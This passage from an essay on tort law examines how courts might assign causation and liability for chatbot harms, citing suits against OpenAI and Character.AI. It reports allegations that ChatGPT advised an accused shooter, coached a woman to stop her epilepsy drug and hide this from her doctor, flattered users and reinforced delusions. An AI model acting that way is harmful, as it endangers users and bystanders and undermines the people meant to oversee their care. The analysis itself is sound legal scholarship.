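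That presumption would not be enough if the tests had only a 40% chance of revealing the fault, but the reasoning in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeals decision, might be. A government hospital had mistakenly told a patient to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to show that a normal dose would have spared her. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. This reasoning fits a case in which a developer skipped testing how its model talks to suicidal users and is then sued over a suicide. It fits less well if the developer cut testing in general and the model failed in a way that no existing test looks for.

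Ramakrishnan regards Calabresi's version of the rule as unusually generous to plaintiffs but finds the same tendency throughout negligence law. Juries usually give one verdict on breach and causation together, so a judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness can let a weak case on causation proceed. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court still ordered full damages. Ramakrishnan infers that strict liability might help plaintiffs less than they hope. If breach were no longer at issue, judges might consider carelessness covertly, or (he calls this speculative) dismiss more claims for lack of proof of causation.

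In the earlier banking example, this more lenient test of causation was enough to make the company buy its monitoring system. But a plaintiff must first prove serious carelessness, which is the expensive part of the case, so the leniency does little for someone who can't afford to do that.

### When somebody else decides to act

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, pleaded not guilty (CBS News, *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*, 2026). Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on what gun and ammunition to use, and on where and at what time of day there would be the most victims (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband died, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and Madison Askins, a wounded bystander, sued in July.

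Askins alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That is more than she needs to prove, because an injury can have several but-for causes. She only has to show that she would probably have escaped injury if OpenAI had been careful. Even this is hard to show when the claim is about factual answers. OpenAI said publicly in response to Joshi's suit that ChatGPT gave factual responses that anyone could have found on the internet, and that it did not encourage anything illegal. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) likewise urges readers to consider what would have happened if the information had not come from ChatGPT. If Ikner could have learned the student union's busy hours from a campus website, ChatGPT's answer about them probably made no difference to the attack.

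That defence is much weaker against another of Askins's allegations, that OpenAI failed to interrupt, suspend or report him. Whether the facts were public doesn't matter to this claim, because the question is whether someone would have stopped him. Askins quotes OpenAI's own description of a process in which a small team reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others, and can ban accounts or refer an imminent threat to the police. To win on this point, she would have to prove that the process existed in April 2025, that it should have caught these chats, that the reviewers would have seen an imminent threat, and that the police would have acted in time. If each of these four steps were independently 80% likely, all four together would be only 41% likely.

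Even if she manages it, that may not be enough, because courts have traditionally also asked whether someone else's free and deliberate act, called a superseding cause, broke the chain between the carelessness and the injury. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan cites, a crime does not excuse someone whose conduct was careless because that crime was likely. The Florida Supreme Court's anthrax decision supports the same rule, and a federal court hearing a Florida injury claim will probably apply Florida law.

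Much therefore depends on what OpenAI could foresee. In September 2026 the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October the company asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Reason adds that most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters, and that someone afraid of a school shooting might well ask what happens after one.

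Those points are fair about any single question, but the dead man's family replies, in a complaint that CyberScoop describes, that ChatGPT could recall earlier conversations and that OpenAI should have seen the threat across hundreds of chats. If the allegations are true, this seems the better argument. Most students who ask about busy hours mean no harm, but Askins alleges that this one had also uploaded pictures of weapons and discussed how many victims it takes to get national attention. Whether OpenAI was careless to miss him still depends partly on how many harmless users the same alarm would have flagged.

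The suit over Bowen Wan's death differs because she acted on the chatbot's advice herself. Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy, took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports her parents' allegations. They say Wan worried that the drug affected her speech and wanted to speak more fluently in job interviews, and that in January 2026 ChatGPT gave her a plan to cut the dose to zero in about 25 days. They say it also advised her not to tell her doctor at a January 29 appointment, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on about February 12. The medical examiner found sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the drug level in her blood was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14.

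OpenAI can point out that people with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medicine, so her parents must show that she probably would have lived without the taper. It can also point out that the schedule was not fast by official standards, since the drug's American label calls for a reduction over at least two weeks. The alleged advice to hide the taper is easier to connect to her death, because a doctor who had known about the taper, or had seen the blood result, would have had two weeks to step in.

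Wan's own decision is unlikely to count as a superseding cause. If the allegations are true, she did what the chatbot told her to do, which is the expected result of giving advice. A jury might reduce the award for her share of the fault, as most states allow, but that would be much better for her parents than losing. An OpenAI spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. The version's removal may affect future risk, but it doesn't change what caused her death.

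### Logs, and not knowing whose model it was

The plaintiffs in these cases can describe the conversations in detail because records survive. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing logs from an account linked to Ikner, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Each request arrives through an account or access key, so the operator can record who asked, when, and what the model answered.

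An open-weight model can run on the user's own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. The user can retrain the model until its output no longer resembles the original, then delete everything. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack carried out with an open model, whose victims will often be unable to show that the attacker used that model rather than another. Requiring victims to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to release open weights, the riskier option. Under negligence, a developer must weigh that advantage against the risk that a jury will find the choice itself careless, a risk it doesn't face under strict liability.

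Logs can also help the defence. In the suit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI relied on the full chat history to argue that ChatGPT did not cause it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. A log establishes what the model wrote, but not what the reader would have done without those messages.

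If a hosting company carelessly kept no records, a plaintiff might rely on *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California decision. A father and son had drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the court made the hotel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. The missing lifeguard is closely parallel to a missing monitoring system that would have stopped an AI agent and recorded what it did. The argument is harder to use against an open-weight developer, which could not have kept such records after release.

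Sometimes a victim knows which product caused the harm but not which company made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court heard a case about DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and the daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have supplied the pills.

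Market-share liability works when the products are equally dangerous, which AI models are not. Suppose one company's model handles 80 million conversations a year and seriously injures one user per million conversations, while a rival's handles 20 million and injures six per million. They cause 80 and 120 injuries a year. If courts split the damages by usage, the safer company pays for 160 of the 200 injuries and the more dangerous one for only 40. If the dangerous company then halves its injury rate, it prevents 60 injuries but pays for only 12 fewer. The rule would make more sense for rival companies that host identical copies of one open-weight model, since a victim might not know which company served the answer.

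Ramakrishnan considers the asbestos cases far more important in practice. Workers had typically breathed fibres from many companies' products over decades, so the ordinary but-for test would have made it very hard for those with cancer to recover from any manufacturer. Courts changed the rules of proof, not always openly, so that a plaintiff could recover without showing whose fibres had caused the cancer. Similar changes could help the family of a user who had talked for months with three chatbots that all encouraged the same delusion.

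But in both groups of cases, the link between the substance and the disease was unusually clear. The cancer that DES caused was extremely rare in young women, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, seldom occurs without asbestos. Scams, break-ins, suicides and psychotic episodes, however, all happened before chatbots existed. For these harms, showing that AI had anything to do with a particular case may be harder than identifying the right company.

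### Harm that shows up only in statistics

A hypothetical companion chatbot has several million users. Each year, 100 of them would be hospitalized for a breakdown even if they never used it, and the chatbot raises the number to 150. All 150 had long, unhappy conversations with it, and nobody can tell from the logs or medical records which 50 breakdowns it caused. The chance that it caused any given breakdown is 50 in 150, or one third. If patients must prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused their breakdown, they all lose, and the company pays nothing for the 50 it caused. If the chatbot instead raises the number to 250, the chance is 150 in 250, or 60%. Every patient can then win, and the company pays for 100 breakdowns it didn't cause.

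Under proportional liability, the company would pay each patient the damages multiplied by the chance that it caused the harm. The table assumes that each breakdown causes a $1 million loss and that everyone sues and proves breach.

| Breakdowns in a year | Caused by the chatbot | Chance it caused any given one | Company pays, more-likely-than-not rule | Company pays, proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
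| 150 | 50 | 33% | $0 | $50 million |
| 190 | 90 | 47% | $0 | $90 million |
| 210 | 110 | 52% | $210 million | $110 million |
| 250 | 150 | 60% | $250 million | $150 million |

The threshold falls where the product doubles the background rate, and it distorts incentives on both sides of that point. A company that goes from 210 breakdowns to 190 saves $210 million by preventing 20. After that, it has no reason to spend money preventing the 90 its product still causes. Under proportional liability, each breakdown it prevents saves it $1 million, which is exactly the incentive required in the economic model.

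American courts have accepted proportional damages mainly in medicine. In some states, a patient whose doctor's carelessness cut the chance of survival from 40% to 10% can recover damages for the lost chance. Litigation costs make this hard to extend to chatbots. With 150 breakdowns, each patient's claim would be worth about $333,000 even if victory were certain. The earlier hypothetical lawsuit cost $350,000 to bring, so at that price nobody would sue alone.

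The percentages are also hard to obtain. Researchers could study asbestos for decades because it stayed the same, but companies replace AI models quickly. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Wan had used, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, at about the time of her death. A chatbot may also help some users while it hurts others. Suppose 100 users would have had breakdowns without it. If it prevented 40 of those breakdowns and caused 30 others, the total would fall to 90, and a study comparing totals would find an improvement without revealing the 30 injuries. If a court somehow learned the true figures and held the company liable for the 30, the company would pay damages even though its product had reduced breakdowns overall.

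### Losses too small to sue over

If a shopping agent overcharges ten million people by $5 each, the total loss is $50 million. Most of those people will never notice, and no sensible person will spend a day in small-claims court to recover $5. The company's expected liability is therefore close to zero, even though it is clear what caused the harm.

Class actions exist largely for this situation. A single customer who notices the overcharge can sue on behalf of all ten million, and the lawyers take their fee from the total. If the fee is a quarter of the award, they stand to earn $12.5 million, which justifies spending a couple of million on experts. Much of the money may never reach the people who lost it, but that matters less for deterrence than for compensation, as long as the company has to give the money up.

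Class actions work best when the company treated everyone the same way. American federal courts generally allow a class action for damages only if the questions class members share outweigh the questions particular to each. An overcharge built into the software meets that test, but harmful advice usually won't, because each user had a different conversation and relied on it differently. The US Supreme Court rejected a huge asbestos settlement in 1997 partly because members' exposures and illnesses varied so much. The 150 chatbot patients would probably face the same objection, so class actions offer the least help with statistical injuries, where suing individually costs so much.

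Privacy claims are better suited to class actions. In May 2026 a ChatGPT user named Amargo Couture brought a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that code on its website passed her questions about health and money to Meta and Google. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) reports the company's defence that she consented when she accepted its privacy policy. The same code presumably ran for many users, which favours a class action. But those users presumably accepted much the same policy, so if the defence works against her, it may work against nearly all of them.

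An arbitration clause can remove the class action, because companies usually pair it with a promise by the customer to bring only individual claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30 in sales tax on phones that the company had advertised as free. California's courts had refused to enforce such promises in many consumer contracts, and the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides that rule. If one in 10,000 of the shopping agent's customers files an individual claim, the company refunds $5,000 of its $50 million. Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, since the company often owes a fee for each one. This restores some of the pressure on the company, but the lawyers first have to find and sign up every client.

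### Harm with no individual plaintiff

When plausible false text is easy to produce, people may come to doubt true reports as well as false ones. Everyone who relies on public information would then be slightly worse off, including people who have never used a chatbot. None of them could show an individual injury or financial loss, so a court would have no one to compensate. A class action wouldn't help, because it only combines claims that its members already have. The same problem arises when a population gradually loses skills or trust in photographs.

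A state can sometimes sue instead. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was dangerous. The state also alleges that users have lost critical thinking skills, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That claim would be hopeless for a single user to bring. Florida can sue without an AI statute because it relies on its general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In September a federal judge returned the case to the state courts, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

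The state also wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river, and officials can ask a court to stop it without showing that a particular person was injured. The public's right to reliable information, if there is one, is far less clear than its right to use a road, and so is a court's ability to protect it without violating the First Amendment. The deception claim looks stronger because it depends on what OpenAI told its customers. For the same reason, it would be of little use against a company that had promised nothing about accuracy, even if its model had produced a lot of false text.

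## What lawsuits over chatbots have changed so far

Families began suing chatbot makers over deaths and injuries in October 2024, so we now have two years of company behaviour to compare with the theory. By early December 2026, nobody had reported a verdict in any of these suits or a date for the first trial. One group of cases settled for undisclosed sums, and the others are at an early stage. The companies have still changed their chatbots a good deal, mostly to protect children and people in distress. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because newspapers, regulators and legislators were asking for similar changes at the same time.

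### The Character.AI settlements

Megan Garcia's lawsuit, which led to the 2025 ruling on chatbots as products, was the first of a few against Character.AI and Google. Fortune (2026) describes another, in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

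Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) calls the settlements the first resolutions in the wave of chatbot suits. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the Associated Press reported that none gave the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the families received a token payment or many millions.

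That secrecy weakens deterrence. A company takes care because it expects to pay, and it bases that expectation partly on what earlier defendants paid. The settlement also left the standard of care unchanged, since no court decided whether running the app without age checks was careless. Character.AI and Google know what they paid. The plaintiffs' lawyers presumably know too, and some of them now have cases against OpenAI. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law, for example, helped bring the first Character.AI suits and now represents people suing over ChatGPT.

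Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as blaming its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits were evidently part of the problem, but the quotation doesn't show how large a part. According to its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company hopes to sell itself under court supervision and will close the platform if it can't.

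The planned sale exposed a weakness in safety measures that a company adopts under pressure but without a court order. Character.AI had by then restricted what minors could do on the platform. Forty state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that these limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Paying for past injuries does not stop a new owner from reopening the chatbot to children, and only that owner's fear of lawsuits or regulators would.

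The bankruptcy also created a risk that the families had not sued over, because Character.AI planned to auction users' private chats along with the platform. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general had already obtained a court-appointed monitor to review it.

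### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died at 16. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and gave him harmful information when it should have ended the conversations. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), lists claims for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices.

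OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help. The company also argues that he broke its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass the safeguards. The argument about the terms might reduce an award, but it does little to show that OpenAI took reasonable care. If OpenAI knew that many teenagers ignored the terms, a jury could reasonably ask what else it did to keep them safe.

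By November 7, 2025, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 13 product liability suits against AI companies. Five were against Character.AI and Google, and eight were against OpenAI, seven of them filed the day before. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, represented by Edelson PC, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Adams was an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was a threat to him. Like the neighbour in the camping-stove example, Adams was a bystander and could not have protected herself by switching to a safer chatbot.

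In February 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together twelve of the cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In the combined proceeding, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, one judge handles the shared preliminary stages of suits from several counties. Unlike members of a class action, the plaintiffs keep their separate claims, so differences between their conversations with ChatGPT are less of an obstacle to handling the cases together.

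Coordination can make suing worthwhile for plaintiffs who would lose money by suing alone. In the earlier hypothetical, a family had an even chance of winning $600,000 but would lose $50,000 on average by suing, because proving breach cost $250,000 and other expenses came to $100,000. If 33 families split the cost of proving breach, each would pay about $7,600 of it and gain about $192,000 on average by suing. They can share that cost only to the extent that the breach is the same in every case. Most of the early suits concern one model, GPT-4o, so evidence about how OpenAI tested it could serve many plaintiffs, but each would still have to prove that the carelessness caused her own family's loss.

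The proceeding has gained suits faster than it has progressed. The judge who coordinated the cases also paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, did not approve a team to lead the plaintiffs' side until August. The proceeding covered 19 suits at about that time, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, and 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

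The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families will have to rely on negligence.

Besides the 33 cases, there are suits elsewhere, including those over the Florida State University shooting. No official count exists, but *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI.

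### A verdict will come after the model has gone

Garcia's son died in February 2024, and her case settled about 22 months later without a judgment. The Raines have waited almost 20 months since their son's death. The closest precedent for how long such a case takes to reach a jury is the litigation over social media and young people's mental health, where the earliest cases date from 2021. Jury selection for the first trial in the California proceeding began on January 27, 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). At that pace, a suit filed in August 2025 would reach a jury around 2030. The chatbot cases may well go faster, because there are dozens of them instead of thousands and Section 230 has so far been less of an obstacle.

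Companies replace chatbot models much faster than courts resolve lawsuits over them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the Raine suit was filed, followed by GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for only 21 months, which is unusually long for a chatbot model. Any verdict on it will concern a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose.

A company that expects to pay eventually still has a reason to be careful now, but a weaker one, because money due later is worth less today. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, damages due in five years weigh 62% as much as damages due now, and damages due in two years weigh 83% as much. In the banking example, the company buys the $2 million monitoring system only if it expects to bear at least two thirds of the harm. If it expects every victim to win in full, it therefore buys the system when the wait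 is two years but not when it is five. Interest on the award, where courts grant it, would offset some of the effect of the delay.

Delay also keeps companies from learning what reasonable care means. A developer designing a crisis response today can read the complaints and OpenAI's replies, but no jury has evaluated either.

### What changed, and what came before it

The table lists the main product changes and the pressures companies faced at the time. The last column is a judgment based on timing and the companies' statements, because their internal deliberations are mostly not public.

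| Date | Change | Suits and other pressures | Due to lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia sues; newspapers cover her case | Probably |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Texas families sue days earlier; Texas opens an investigation | Probably, in part |
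| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users | Users complain; no injury suit against OpenAI yet | No |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Raine suit in August; letters from attorneys general; Federal Trade Commission inquiry; Senate hearing | Probably, in part |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports retraining ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in crisis | The same pressures | Can't tell |
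| November 2025 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chat | Three suits in September; federal inquiry; new California chatbot statute; Senate bill | Can't tell |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages in order to apply limits for teenagers | California's statute takes effect; more suits | Can't tell |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Suits over GPT-4o; few remaining users | Can't tell |
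| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Dozens of private suits; Florida's suit; Meta's settlement with the states | Can't tell |

Character.AI's changes in late 2024 are the strongest case for crediting liability. They came within days of the suits, before any chatbot statute applied. Newspaper coverage also had an influence, but much of it drew on Garcia's complaint, so her suit deserves some credit even if the company was responding to the bad publicity.

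OpenAI's parental controls are nearly as good an example. On the day the Raines sued, the company said it would introduce them, and a week later it promised them within a month. The letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry came later, so they can't explain the announcement, though they may have affected how quickly OpenAI delivered the controls or how much it included. But 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit, so liability was not the only pressure.

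OpenAI clearly reversed the flattering update for a reason other than litigation. It withdrew the update about a week after release, which Edelson PC notes was less than three weeks after Adam Raine's death, and months before his parents sued. Users had been posting absurd examples of its praise. Customers also helped keep GPT-4o itself available. OpenAI removed the model when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it for paying users who missed it. When the company later retired the model, it said that only about one user in a thousand still chose it on a given day. Lawyers may have welcomed the retirement, but OpenAI would probably have retired such a little-used model anyway.

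Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the largest change in the table and one of the hardest to attribute to a single cause. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Three more families had also just sued it, and California's governor had signed a statute on companion chatbots a few weeks earlier.

Meta offers a rough comparison, because none of the 13 product liability suits in the November 2025 count was against it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks Meta said it was training them to avoid romantic conversations and discussion of self-harm with teenagers. Press coverage and angry senators were apparently enough to produce changes like those at OpenAI and Character.AI. But Meta's lawyers could read the complaints against its rivals, and a suit against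 one company can make another more careful.

The pressures also reinforce each other. Garcia campaigned for the California statute, and the Raines testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reports the group's count that, by April 2026, 25 states were considering laws on chatbot makers' liability and three had enacted protections. Companies could anticipate such laws, so a change they made before a statute took effect might still have been a response to it. To judge whether tort liability and reputation are enough, separating their effects from each other matters less than separating both from the effect of expected legislation, which the record after autumn 2025 does not allow.

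None of the changes followed a verdict, and those that look most like responses to liability came within days of a complaint. This timing suggests that companies react to the prospect of damages and the publicity together, and that the changes tend to address whatever the latest complaint was about.

It is unclear whether these changes have reduced harm. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its retrained model gave undesirable answers in sensitive mental-health conversations 65% to 80% less often, but those were the company's own tests. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age estimation and retired GPT-4o. According to Focal News, his family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father said the family had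 never worried about ChatGPT, and parental controls work only if a parent turns them on. One disputed case can't establish whether such deaths have become rarer, and nobody has published figures that could.

### Suits that no victim can start

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states are suing under general consumer protection law rather than bringing injury claims, and they mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. Their examples range from encouraging suicide and delusions to giving bad tax advice. Iowa adds a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

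A state suit alleging deception avoids much of what makes tort claims difficult. The state has to prove what the company told consumers and why it was misleading, but it generally does not have to show that a particular answer caused a particular death. The potential penalties are also large. Florida's consumer law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted each of a million users as one violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. Stan also puts the possible penalties in Florida's case in the billions. Judges have discretion and usually set penalties far below the maximum.

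States can also ask for changes to the product. The eight states suing OpenAI want court orders that would make it modify ChatGPT and strengthen its protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. An order like that would amount to safety regulation for a single company. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, pointed to its protections for teenagers, and said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry. It has a point about industry-wide policies, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

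These suits count against the claim that tort alone is enough. They need no AI statute, but they depend on public officials, and an injured person can't make an attorney general sue. A private suit can prompt an investigation. The Illinois Attorney General's Office says that several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 wrongful death case. But officials still decide which harms to pursue, and they have chosen a famous company and children's safety, both of which appeal to voters. The owner of the flat damaged by the stove shop's bot could not expect eight states to take up her case.

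Deception law also covers only what companies say. The states fault OpenAI for not fulfilling a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and for the age rating it claimed for its app. A company can reduce this kind of liability by keeping its promises or, at lower cost, by making fewer of them.

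## How the threat of suit affects testing and disclosure

A company can reduce its liability by making its product safer, or by leaving the danger hard to prove. Testing helps a company find and fix dangers, but it also creates evidence of them. If a developer studies how its chatbot affects depressed users and finds that some get worse, it can retrain the model, but anyone the model has already injured can demand the study in discovery. The study would help that person prove causation, which is often the weakest part of a claim. It would also show that the company knew of the danger, and juries can award punitive damages against a company that knowingly disregarded a danger.

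Ramakrishnan points out that market pressure already discourages this kind of research, because bad results can frighten customers, and that the prospect of lawsuits discourages it further. Liability and reputation, which are meant to make a company careful, can also make it reluctant to look for problems.

### When it pays not to know

In another invented example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a fault that would cause $50 million of harm. A $500,000 study would reveal any such fault, and $2 million of retraining would then halve the harm. The study is well worth doing for society, because together with any retraining it costs an average of $900,000 and prevents an average of $5 million of harm.

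The developer's own calculation depends on how the study would change the injured users' chances in court. The table uses an assumed 30% chance that they would win if the developer had never run the study.

| Does the developer run the study? | Chance that injured users win | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No | 30% | $3.0 million |
| Yes, and it makes no difference in court | 30% | $2.4 million |
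| Yes, and plaintiffs use it to prove causation and knowledge | 80% | $4.9 million |
| Yes, and the jury accepts it as evidence of reasonable care | 10% | $1.4 million |

With these figures, the study saves the developer money as long as the users whom retraining fails to protect would win fewer than 42% of their suits. If the study also exposed the developer to punitive damages equal to the compensation, the threshold would fall to 21%, and the developer would skip the study even if it left those users' chances of winning at 30%.

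Courts could also make developers pay more when they fail to study their models. If users injured by an unstudied model won 60% of the time, skipping the study would cost the developer $6 million on average, and the developer would run it even if it expected plaintiffs to make full use of the results. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would make it easier for victims to win, but only if they can prove causation.

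American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove carelessness, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. But most courts have not extended that protection to a company's own investigation of the accident. A developer therefore takes little legal risk by retraining a model after an injury, but more by writing down what was wrong with the old one.

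### The earlier argument about toxic chemicals

Lawyers noticed this problem long before chatbots. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that the rules on proving causation encourage manufacturers to remain ignorant of what their products do. Someone who blames a chemical for their cancer needs research linking the two. If neither the manufacturer nor anyone else has done that research, the claim fails, however dangerous the chemical is.

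The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found that basic safety facts were unavailable for most of the important chemicals in American commerce, which fits the argument. The finding doesn't show how much of this ignorance was due to tort law, since regulators had not required the tests either. Regulation can also discourage testing. Wagner (2004) complains that existing laws fail to make companies assess the harm they may cause, and then impose more regulation on those that do. She adds that when the stakes are high, companies will also spend money to discredit public research.

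Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI, mainly because much of the expertise and technology is inside the companies building the most advanced models. A university chemist can buy a solvent and test it on mice without asking the manufacturer. Outside researchers can test a chatbot that is on the market, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or its training records. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the companies they now test, and depend on those companies for access. Regulators also press the makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test and report, but without an AI statute, AI developers face much less of that pressure.

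He sees no reason to expect AI companies to be much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he does not claim that they act only out of self-interest. The dangers that worry him most, such as models that escape human control or help people make biological weapons, are also among the least understood. Failing to study them could lead to far more harm than failing to study a known side effect.

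*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that liability rules should require companies to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. It builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy," under which a court could make a defendant pay for research into its product's effects. This remedy suits chemicals better than chatbots, because a five-year study would probably outlast the model it examined, although the findings might still help with its successors.

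### What lawsuits bring to light

Under negligence, a company also has a good reason to test, because its test records are evidence that it took reasonable care. OpenAI is using its records this way in the Raine case. Ramakrishnan adds that, under negligence, a general counsel can tell executives that thorough testing may save the company from a ruinous judgment. Under strict liability, the same lawyer could only say that testing might prevent an accident.

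Negligence suits also inform the public. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, regard this as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. To prove carelessness, the plaintiff's lawyers have to find out what the company knew and which precautions it rejected. Outsiders can then learn whether the accident was bad luck or a sign of how the company operates, and customers can avoid careless firms. Jacob and Shapira argue that bad publicity therefore reduces demand for a risky company's services, and they use this to answer the objection that negligence does little to limit activity levels.

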